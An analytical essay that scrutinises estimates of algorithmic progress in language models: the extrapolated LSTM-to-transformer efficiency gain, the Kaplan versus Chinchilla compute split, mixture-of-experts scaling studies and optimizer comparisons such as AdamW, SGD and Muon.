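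For a transformer trained with compute budget C, the gain is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. The two lines cross at about 10^13 FLOP. Below that, the LSTM would be the better choice, though lines fitted to larger runs aren't very reliable there.

The gain of 25 already needs some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about eight times the compute used for the largest LSTM. That model has 20.5 million parameters and saw 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10^17 FLOP at the usual six operations per parameter per token. The slope is also fitted over a short range of compute. The first version of the paper fitted its lines only to results from 10^16 FLOP upward, and under that rule the LSTM's line would rest on a single tenfold range.

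### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

The headline figure applies to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's 2023 value for the compute frontier (the rising trend of training compute among notable models). That is about five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM run used.

| Modern transformer's budget (FLOP) | Reducible loss | LSTM needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
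| 1.2 × 10^15 | 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 | about 7 |
| 3.4 × 10^16 | 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | about 25 |
| 10^19 | 1.5 | 2.2 × 10^21 | about 220 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10^25 | about 3,600 |

These gains are for a fixed transformer compute budget. If we instead fix the LSTM's budget at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the transformer matches it with about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 365 times.

Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors, 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, to get their total of 3,360. (The rounded factors give 3,386.) The factor of 352 is the gain from replacing an LSTM with a 2017-style transformer whose developers followed early, mistaken advice on how to split compute between parameters and data. Correcting that split gives the factor of 3.7. The factor of 2.6 comes from later refinements and mixture-of-experts designs, which the paper treats as independent of scale.

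The experiment doesn't measure the 352 directly, because none of its transformers used the mistaken split. The paper gets that figure by taking the gain of its own 2017-style transformer over the LSTM and dividing out the benefit of the better split. Multiplying by 3.7 puts that benefit back, so the factor affects how the total is divided between the transformer and the better split, but not the total itself. The published fits confirm this. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they give a gain of about 1,400 from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer, close to 352 × 3.7, which is about 1,300. The part of the total that grows with scale comes entirely from extending two fitted lines.

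### What "88% scale-dependent" means

The paper attributes 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent innovations. Efficiency factors multiply, so the percentage is calculated from their logarithms, which add. The scale-dependent factors multiply to about 1,300, whose base-10 logarithm is 3.11. The total gain is 3,360, whose logarithm is 3.53, and 3.11/3.53 is 88%.

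Scale-independent innovations reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 2.6, so they saved 62% of the compute needed before, not 12%. Without them, the total efficiency gain would be about 1,300-fold instead of 3,360-fold.

The share also counts an innovation's entire gain as scale-dependent, including the advantage it already has in small runs. In the published fits, the 2017-style transformer is about 7 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3. Without that factor, the growth of the gain with compute accounts for about 64% of the logarithm. The 88% figure also depends on the compute budget. At 10^17 FLOP, the same fits give a gain of about 29 times from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer, and the scale-dependent share drops to 78%.

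The total of 3,360 times is still a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000 times implied by Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate. In the first version, the shortfall was a factor of 3.2. The paper suggests that data selection, better tokenizers and a long tail of small innovations explain the remainder. Its experiments hold data and tokenizer fixed, so they can't test the first two explanations.

### How much the total moves

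Comparing the two versions helps test how stable the extrapolation is. From the first to the second, the reported gain rose from 6.3 to 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and from 26 to 29 at a loss of 4.4, yet the total for 2023 halved. The ratio of the gain at the lower loss to the gain at the higher loss fell from 4.1 to 3.7, so the lines diverge more slowly, and over five orders of magnitude this outweighs the higher starting point. The scale-dependent part of the total fell from about 2,700 to 1,300, while the scale-independent part stayed at about 2.6.

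Gundlach and colleagues added a sensitivity analysis to the current version. They changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, which means an LSTM exponent of about 0.074 or 0.061 instead of 0.067.

| How the line is changed | Gap 25% smaller | Published gap | Gap 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 3,360 | 35,860 |
| Coefficient held fixed | 17 | 3,360 | 2.16 million |

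In the anchored version, the line pivots on its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, so the loss there stays the same and only the extrapolation changes. Holding the coefficient fixed instead pivots the line on its value at 1 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude lower. This moves the LSTM's predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP by 0.7 to 0.9 nats, although researchers have measured that loss. The fixed-coefficient range, from 17 to 2.16 million, therefore includes lines that don't fit the data. The anchored range, from 485 to 35,860, is the better guide, though it still spans a factor of 74.

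Whether 25% is a reasonable error depends on its source. The confidence interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, which would put the total between roughly 2,400 and 4,700. But the interval covers only scatter around the fitted line, and it is probably too narrow even for that, because neighbouring points on one training curve aren't independent. According to the paper, the larger errors probably come from tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data.

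Of these, the irreducible loss looks least worrying. When the researchers estimated it from the data, it came out close to 1.9 for all three model families, and refits with values between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total much less than the exponent gap did. Muennighoff and colleagues had found 1.87 for transformers on C4 in 2023. The experiment alone is weak evidence for any particular value, because even its largest transformer stays about 2 nats above the assumed irreducible loss.

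The fitted line for the modern transformer, however, does not match results from larger training runs. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it gives a loss of 2.66, while the curve of Hoffmann and colleagues, which is based on much larger models, gives 2.11. That curve has an exponent of 0.154, compared with 0.093 for the small models. The two studies used different text and tokenizers, and Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which makes prediction harder. These differences may explain much of the gap. Still, it would be surprising if a line fitted to models of under 30 million parameters stayed straight for another five orders of magnitude of compute.

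How much the gain grows depends on the ratio of the two exponents, so it would be the same if both lines steepened in proportion. The figure of 3,360 is too low if only the transformer's line steepens, and too high if the LSTM's steepens more.

### Whether the LSTM was a fair baseline

A scaling exponent depends on both the architecture and how it is made bigger. In this experiment, the transformers grew in width and depth, while the LSTMs grew only in width.

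Most of the LSTM's parameters are also outside its recurrent layer. Every model has an embedding table, which assigns a vector to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. At width 384, the table has 50,257 × 384, or 19.3 million, parameters, which is 94% of the largest LSTM's total. The recurrent layer, which processes the sequence, has about 1.2 million. The models also use the table as their output layer, to score every token in the vocabulary at each position, so it accounts for most of the LSTM's compute as well.

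The table is also a large overhead in small transformers, but its share falls quickly as they get wider. It makes up about 98% of the transformer at width 32 and about 44% at width 256, while its share of the LSTM falls only from 99.5% to 94%. Part of the transformer's steeper slope may therefore come from this faster drop in overhead. If so, the LSTM's slope would steepen in larger models, once the recurrent layers dominate, and the extrapolated gain is too large.

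This doesn't prove that the exponent is wrong. A wider table also lowers the loss by giving each token a richer representation, and parameter counts don't show how much that contributes. But results from small models have been misleading before. The paper cites later work that attributes the mistaken advice on splitting compute partly to small model sizes and to the neglect of embedding parameters. An LSTM experiment with a vocabulary of a few thousand tokens could check the exponent with little compute.

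The LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 steps, while the transformers learned from all 128 tokens of a passage. Researchers often impose such a cutoff on recurrent networks to limit memory use. The LSTM can carry information further than 32 steps, but it gets no direct signal for learning to do so. This handicap may grow with model size, because larger models have already learned the short-range patterns and have more to gain from distant ones. If so, it would also flatten the LSTM's line.

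To defend their use of a single layer, Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs over the same range, with a separate search for the learning rate. The two-layer models did worse at every scale and had a lower exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Melis and colleagues, who found that one layer works best at around 10 million parameters, and *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), which recommends one layer for every 256 units of width.

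This is a good defence within the tested range, since the rule gives between one and two layers at width 384, but it doesn't hold for the extrapolation. An LSTM trained with 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount needed to match the modern transformer of 2023, would have about 440 billion parameters at 40 training tokens per parameter. With a single layer, it would be more than 230,000 units wide. The same depth rule would give it about 94 layers of 24,000 units each. The fitted line describes how single-layer LSTMs scale, but no competent developer would build a single-layer LSTM of this size.

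The two-layer LSTM may also have failed because it lacked the layer normalisation and residual connections that Droppo and Elibol use in their deeper LSTMs. Layer normalisation keeps the values inside the network in a stable range, and residual connections let a layer's input bypass that layer. Both techniques are older than the transformer, so an LSTM that used them would still be a fair reference for 2017.

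### What other experiments found

Forethought calls the LSTM comparison good evidence that scale-dependent algorithms matter, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that the transformer's lead grows with scale. Both rely on Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, so they don't confirm it independently. The closest independent test comes from speech.

Droppo and Elibol, two researchers at Amazon, trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of a recording. Following their depth rule, they added layers to the LSTMs as the models grew. Both families approached the same irreducible loss. The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, so halving it took 63.5 times as much compute for an LSTM and 33.7 times as much for a transformer. LSTMs were better at small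 sizes, but transformers overtook them as the models grew.

The effect in the speech study, which doesn't have the single-layer problem, is in the same direction as in the text experiment but smaller. The ratio of exponents is 1.18 for speech and 1.39 for text, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.5 for speech and 2.4 for text. Starting from a gain of 7 at 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, the speech ratio would lead to a gain of about 120 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 3,600 for the text ratio.

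Speech is a different task with a different loss, and Droppo and Elibol give no error bars for their slopes. They also describe a single learning-rate schedule and mention no separate tuning for each family. The figure of 120 therefore only illustrates how much the estimate depends on the ratio. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP could settle the disagreement, because the two ratios predict gains of about 35 and 220 at that budget. This is only about a hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM run in the text experiment.

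Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers on text in an early study of scaling laws. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. They plotted the results against model size, so the comparison doesn't provide a second pair of compute exponents. It does suggest that a growing gap could come from transformers making better use of long contexts. If so, using passages of 128 tokens would understate the transformer's advantage, while cutting the LSTM's training signal at 32 steps would overstate it.

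Two studies seem to be evidence against a change of slope. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training data increases in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better architectures shifted the curves without changing their exponents. *Data scaling laws in NMT* also found that LSTMs and transformers had the same exponent in machine translation.

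Both studies are compatible with the result of Gundlach and colleagues, because they measured a different exponent. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with exponents α_N for parameters and β for data, the compute exponent at the best split is

α = α_N·β/(α_N + β)

The fitted exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data give a compute exponent of 0.154. If LSTMs have the same data exponent as transformers but gain less from extra parameters, their parameter exponent would have to be about 0.18, rather than 0.34, to reduce the compute exponent by the ratio 0.067/0.093. That is a large drop, but it is plausible for a network that uses its extra parameters to widen a single layer.

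A newer recurrent design scales almost as well as the transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 2-style transformers with xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM. Several of its authors work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. The 672 training runs used models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute range includes the budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate.

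xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every budget. At 22 tokens per parameter, close to the best split for a transformer, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. At higher ratios they differed by 0.001 or 0.002. These are slopes of the total loss, with nothing subtracted, so their size isn't comparable with 0.067 and 0.093, but their ratio gives a rough comparison.

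| Recurrent network | Its exponent | Transformer's exponent | Change in the transformer's relative efficiency per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM, text | 0.067 | 0.093 | 2.4 times |
| Deeper LSTM, speech | 0.167 | 0.197 | 1.5 times |
| xLSTM, text | 0.047 | 0.050 | 1.2 times |

Beck and colleagues also found that the best models of both kinds fall close to a single line when loss is plotted against model size. They attribute xLSTM's lead to its using less compute to process a sequence, which leaves more for a larger model. The comparison used contexts of 8,192 tokens, where attention takes a lot of compute, and the lead grew with context length. The lead would probably be smaller on short passages like those in the LSTM experiment.

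xLSTM is not the LSTM of 2017. It uses a different memory cell that can train on a whole sequence in parallel, and it alternates these cells with the same kind of feedforward layers that transformers have. Its results therefore don't refute the measured slope for the older network. They do make it unlikely that recurrence as such causes a poor exponent. The cause may lie in the old memory cell, in the missing feedforward layers or in the way the networks were enlarged, and the experiment of Gundlach and colleagues varies all of these at once.

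An estimate of past software progress depends less on the cause than on what developers in 2017 would have built with more compute. The transformer's gain would probably be smaller when measured against a deep LSTM with residual connections than against a plain single-layer one. The evidence from text and speech supports an advantage for transformers that grows with scale. The factor of 3,360 also assumes that the slopes of very small models continue to 10^22 FLOP and beyond, which no published LSTM run in these studies comes close to testing.

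## Which other innovations gain, hold or lose value with scale

Replacing LSTMs with transformers was only one source of past software progress. Since 2017, developers have also altered the transformer's components, changed how they divide compute between model size and data, and built models that use only part of their parameters for each token. The gains from these changes depend on scale to very different degrees.

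### The transformer's later refinements

Gundlach and colleagues used ablation to measure what each refinement contributed. They removed or reverted one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trying at least three learning rates for each variant. They then compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest level that all of them reached.

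| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each feedforward layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the network represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Position of the normalisation step | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

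Other researchers' estimates of the benefit of rotary encoding range from 10% to 70%. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on passage length, which was only 128 tokens in their experiments.

The ablations were all at one model size, so they can't show whether any of these gains grows with compute. The evidence on that comes from the LSTM experiment, in which the 2017-style or "Retro" transformer, which lacks all these refinements, had an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. Taken literally, this difference multiplies the combined gain by 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, or by about 2 between 10^15 FLOP and the largest runs of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements as scale-independent, which is reasonable because imperfect tuning could easily produce a difference this small. But one refinement could steepen the curve while another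 flattens it, so their inference that no single refinement changes the slope much doesn't strictly follow.

Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. The measured figure is 1.33.

One reason is that an ablation measures a component's value when all the other modern components are present. Suppose that two components each reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 alone but by a factor of 2 together. Removing either one from the finished model then raises the compute needed by a factor of 2/1.1, or about 1.8. Multiplying the two ablation results gives 3.3, although the components together save only a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original Model T. Ablations err in the other direction when two components solve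 the same problem, because each looks dispensable while the other is still there.

The method of measurement also accounts for part of the gap. The 1.33 figure comes from scaling curves fitted to many models, while the ablations compare individual training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs of the modern and Retro transformers, they found a combined gain of 2.7. Measured this way, multiplying the ablation results overstates the total by a factor of 1.3, rather than the factor of 2.7 implied by the scaling curves. The refinements probably do overlap, but how much is uncertain.

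Adding up a list of published improvements is therefore likely to overestimate their total. The main study avoids this by using the lower measured figure. Its factor of 2.6 for scale-independent innovations is roughly 1.33 multiplied by an assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models rather than more text. Under their rule, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 5.4 times as many parameters but see only 1.9 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

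Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules. They assumed that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and that developers had followed the older rule exactly. If C is the compute of a model trained under Kaplan's rule, a model trained under the Chinchilla rule matches it with C/M(C), where

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

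The two terms in brackets are the parts of the loss caused by limited model size and limited data under Kaplan's rule.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla rule: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million, 6 billion | 230 million, 7 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.85 |
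| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

These gains are calculated at a fixed compute budget for the old method. If the new method's budget is fixed at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, the gain is about 7.

The two rules nearly agree at 10^19 FLOP. Below that, Kaplan's rule makes models too small, and the gain is a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP. Above it, Kaplan's rule makes models too large and trains them on too little data. The gain therefore shrinks and then grows as compute increases, and a constant multiplier can't describe that pattern.

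At very large budgets, almost all of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data, and it falls with an exponent of only 0.076, about half the 0.154 of Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for this range, but it converges slowly, and at 10^23 FLOP its gain of 3.0 is too low by a factor of about 2.5. The simpler law leaves out the model-size term, which still makes up 13% of the reducible loss, and the exponent of 6.5 magnifies the resulting error.

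No experiment has measured these gains directly. Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which rule many developers used, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

Kaplan's rule was wrong largely because it came from small experiments. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated those experiments in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and obtained an exponent for model size close to Kaplan's original 0.88 (the rule above uses an adjusted value of 0.73). They then corrected the method step by step. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the final layer's compute, which is a large share of a small model's total, so they underestimated how much compute small models used. Counting that layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.

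The next correction was to warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run. At 10^17 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gives a training run of only about 0.6 billion tokens, which would have ended before warmup did. This made smaller models trained for longer look best at small budgets, which exaggerated how fast model size should grow with compute. Fixing the warmup lowered the exponent to 0.60, much closer to the roughly 0.5 implied by equal growth in model size and training data.

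Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by simulation. They used the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left out embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had. A line fitted to the simulated results had an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Leaving out embedding parameters matters because, by Pearce and Song's formula, they make up half of all parameters in a model with about 10 million others. Researchers can therefore derive two different scaling rules from the same data and architecture, depending on whether they count embedding parameters and how small their models are.

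### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward layer with many parallel ones, called experts. A small network, the router, sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without using more compute per token. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters on every token.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixture-of-experts models. They took a constant twofold gain from earlier comparisons and noted that the gain from newer designs may depend on scale. The results of three larger studies differ on the size of the gain and whether it grows with scale.

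#### A gain that shrinks

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) found that experts improved performance at every model size they tested, but less in larger models. For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, they trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters active for each token. By their fitted formula, a model with 15 million active parameters, 64 experts and the best of three routing methods performs as well as a dense model about six times its size. At 1.3 billion active parameters, the factor is about three. These are also the compute gains, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, 130 billion.

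The extrapolated benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters with the best router and at about 85 billion with the other two. Clark and colleagues warn that these cutoffs are very sensitive to small errors in the fit, and say they should rise if models train on more tokens.

#### Gains that grow

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both the number of tokens and the size of the experts. They fitted a loss formula to over 100 training runs and found the best settings for each compute budget. With these settings, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Above 10^25 FLOP, the dense model needs more than 40 times as much.

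This growth is slow, about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, and may be even slower. When I recomputed the gain from the published coefficients, which are rounded, I got about 19 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP and 28 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data for each budget. They found a smaller gain than Krajewski and colleagues, but one that grows faster. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, each about a sixth as wide as the model itself, their formula gives these gains:

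| Mixture-of-experts model's compute (FLOP) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.9 |
| 10^20 | 4.6 |
| 10^22 | 7.2 |
| 10^25 (extrapolated) | 14.5 |

A test of the prediction for 10^22 FLOP compared a mixture-of-experts model, which has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, which took about seven times as much compute for the dense model. Their final losses differed by about 0.01 nats, and the mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0. This supports a compute gain of about 7 at that budget. It is weaker evidence that the gain grows with scale, a claim that rests on fits to runs between about 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

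Tian and colleagues think Krajewski and colleagues found larger gains partly because their study activated a smaller share of its experts and used the same training settings throughout. Settings that suit one kind of model can make the other look inefficient, so the lower estimate from Tian and colleagues seems more reliable. Both studies count only arithmetic operations, not the extra memory and communication that experts require.

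#### Whether a fixed token count explains the disagreement

Both later studies attribute the shrinking gain to Clark and colleagues' use of 130 billion tokens for every model. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from additional data. Under Tian and colleagues' formulas, they get about 1.5 times as many tokens as dense models at 10^20 FLOP. With a fixed token count, experts therefore help small models, which get plenty of data, more than large ones.

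The smallest models were trained on about 8,700 tokens per active parameter, an unusually favourable amount, and the largest on about 100. Even 100 is above the usual recommendation of 20, so the measured decline can't simply be the result of training the large models on too little data.

Clark and colleagues' own results suggest that extra data only modestly increases the advantage of using experts. When they trained models with 15 million active parameters for four times as long, the loss fell by 0.05 nats without experts and by 0.07 nats with 512 experts. The advantage grew by 0.02 nats, which is small next to the more than 0.5 nats that the researchers' fits gave before the longer training. Data could matter more in larger models, which are further from the limit of what they can learn.

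With 130 billion tokens and full-size experts, the formula of Krajewski and colleagues gives a gain of about 5.5 at 15 million active parameters, close to Clark and colleagues' figure of 6. At 1.3 billion active parameters, well beyond the sizes Krajewski and colleagues trained, it gives about 11, compared with Clark and colleagues' 3. The formula therefore doesn't reproduce a shrinking gain, even when the number of tokens is fixed.

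The fixed token count is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Clark and colleagues also used full-size experts in every second layer, and their cutoffs varied tenfold depending on the router. The later studies are still the better guide for estimating software progress, because they compare each kind of model near its own best split between size and data.

#### What a growing gain does to the scale-dependent share

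Forethought cites the two later studies to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale-dependent innovations. Replacing the constant factor of 2 with either study's gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP shows how much difference this makes. The last column includes only the growth in gains above about 10^15 FLOP.

| Assumed mixture-of-experts gain | Total gain over the LSTM | Share from scale-dependent innovations | Share from growth alone |
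|---|---|---|---|
| 2, constant | 3,360 | 88% | 64% |
| 7.4, growing (Tian and colleagues) | 12,500 | 97% | 73% |
| 27, growing (Krajewski and colleagues) | 45,000 | 98% | 58% |

The usual share rises to 97% or 98% in both cases, mainly because the whole mixture-of-experts gain changes category. Growth alone accounts for a smaller share under Krajewski and colleagues' figures than under the original assumption, because most of the gain they report is already present in small runs.

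The new totals are also less certain than the old one. They assume that the gain from experts multiplies fully with the other gains, which the ablations give reason to doubt. They also apply designs from 2024 and 2025 to a history that ends in 2023. Older models usually had full-size experts. When extended to full-size experts, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of only 2.6 at 10^22 FLOP, although Krajewski and colleagues' formula gives about 10 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A constant factor of 2 may therefore be roughly right up to 2023 but too low since then.

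### What sets the scaling exponent

The gains can be compared by how much each one grows when the new method's compute increases tenfold.

| Change | Growth in the gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule, approaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 times |
| One-layer LSTM to modern transformer | 2.4 times |
| Dense to mixture of experts, Tian and colleagues | 1.3 times |
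| Dense to mixture of experts, Krajewski and colleagues | 1.15 times |
| Retro to modern transformer | 1.1 times |

Researchers disagree about why some changes alter the slope and others barely do. One view is that the structure of the data sets the exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this view. Suppose the data vary along d independent directions and a model with N parameters divides this space into about N regions. The width of each region then shrinks as N^(−1/d), and the error falls as a power of that width. The exponent depends on d, a property of the data, so a better architecture can reduce the error at every size but can't make it fall faster as models grow. The parallel curves that Hestness and colleagues found across several tasks fit this account.

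Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) compared a range of architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that they scale differently, so the best one at a small size may not be the best at a larger size. For mixture-of-experts models, however, Gundlach and colleagues interpret the study's results as noisy but showing similar scaling.

The two views are compatible if the data determine the steepest possible slope and a poor method falls short of it. The argument from data assumes a model turns additional parameters into finer distinctions, which a model short of training text can't do. Under Kaplan's rule, the exponent eventually falls to half its Chinchilla value, although neither the data nor the architecture has changed. A one-layer LSTM may have a similar bottleneck, because it has to compress everything it has read into a single internal state.

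On this reading, the effect of a change depends strongly on scale when the change removes a bottleneck, and later improvements mostly shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. Mixture of experts fits this pattern fairly well, since the coefficients from Krajewski and colleagues imply compute exponents of 0.0645 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.0632 for dense ones, a difference of only 2%.

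This account is still a conjecture, and it doesn't imply that today's transformers have reached the steepest possible slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports steeper curves for two modified transformers. A bottleneck may also have no visible effect until models are much larger than those in most experiments. Kaplan's rule, for example, barely reduces compute efficiency at 10^19 FLOP but reduces it by a factor of seven at 10^23.

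## How small compute budgets distort measured progress

Researchers usually test new methods with far less compute than the training runs they care about. These small experiments understate the gain from an innovation that helps more as compute grows, and overstate the gain from one that helps less. If researchers tune the older method poorly, they will also overrate the new one. And if they use small runs to screen ideas, they discard those that help only in large runs.

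If an algorithmic gain grows with scale, small experiments understate it, and the error compounds as the gap in compute widens. When the gain grows by a factor of g for each tenfold increase in compute, an experiment n such steps below the target understates it by a factor of g^n. Tian and colleagues found that the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows by a factor of about 1.26 per step. At that rate, a test at 10^19 FLOP understates the gain at 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 4.

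### AdamW and SGD

Optimizers are a good example of how much tuning matters, because researchers have repeatedly compared the same few. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to that parameter. AdamW also divides each step by the recent size of the parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move appreciably.

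Gundlach and colleagues found AdamW 1.67 times as efficient as SGD in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then trained models of several sizes with each optimizer and saw little difference in slope, which suggests that the gain is constant across model sizes. However, the SGD runs were unstable, and the researchers found them nearly impossible to scale with batches of more than 128 passages.

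In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trace much of SGD's disadvantage to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning both SGD and Adam, a close relative of AdamW. SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 passages but fell behind as batches grew. With even less text per batch, SGD outperformed Adam in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

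SGD also caught up when it had more steps. The small test by Gundlach and colleagues ran for only about 9,000 steps, so the factor of 1.67 may partly reflect SGD's slow start.

The practical advantage of AdamW probably grows with scale, because large training runs need large batches to keep many chips busy. Experiments that keep the batch small can't show this. Counting only FLOP hides it too, since small batches take more time but no more arithmetic.

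### Muon, SOAP and AdamW

Most optimizer comparisons now test newer methods against AdamW. Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and use its structure to choose each update, while AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. This suggests they expected Muon to help in large runs, but it doesn't show how much it helped.

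Papers that introduce new optimizers often claim to halve the compute AdamW needs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that a poorly tuned baseline can produce an apparent gain of this size. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW up to twice as efficient.

They then compared 11 optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest. No optimizer beat tuned AdamW by more than 1.4 times. The gains from Muon and SOAP fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

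Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers derived a rule for scaling each optimizer's learning rate with model size, and made weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) inversely proportional to the network's width. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the gains quickly disappeared.

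Wen and colleagues may have tuned Muon too little in their larger models. As models grew, they adjusted four settings for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon, because holding Muon's other settings fixed had kept the loss within 0.0064 nats of the best in smaller models. An error of 0.0064 nats at 1.2 billion parameters is equivalent to about 5% of the training data under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Correcting it would raise Muon's gain from 1.1 to only about 1.15, so insufficient tuning explains the disagreement only if the error grew much larger in the extrapolation.

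Other results also suggest that the gain stays steady as models grow. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports losses at 124, 350 and 760 million parameters. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 for the total loss, these imply gains of about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3 times for Muon, and 1.5 times at all three sizes for SOAP. The differences between sizes are within the error bars. *Muon* (2025) reports a twofold gain that rises slightly with size, but its experiments used AdamW's settings for Muon, so they don't show the effect of separate tuning.

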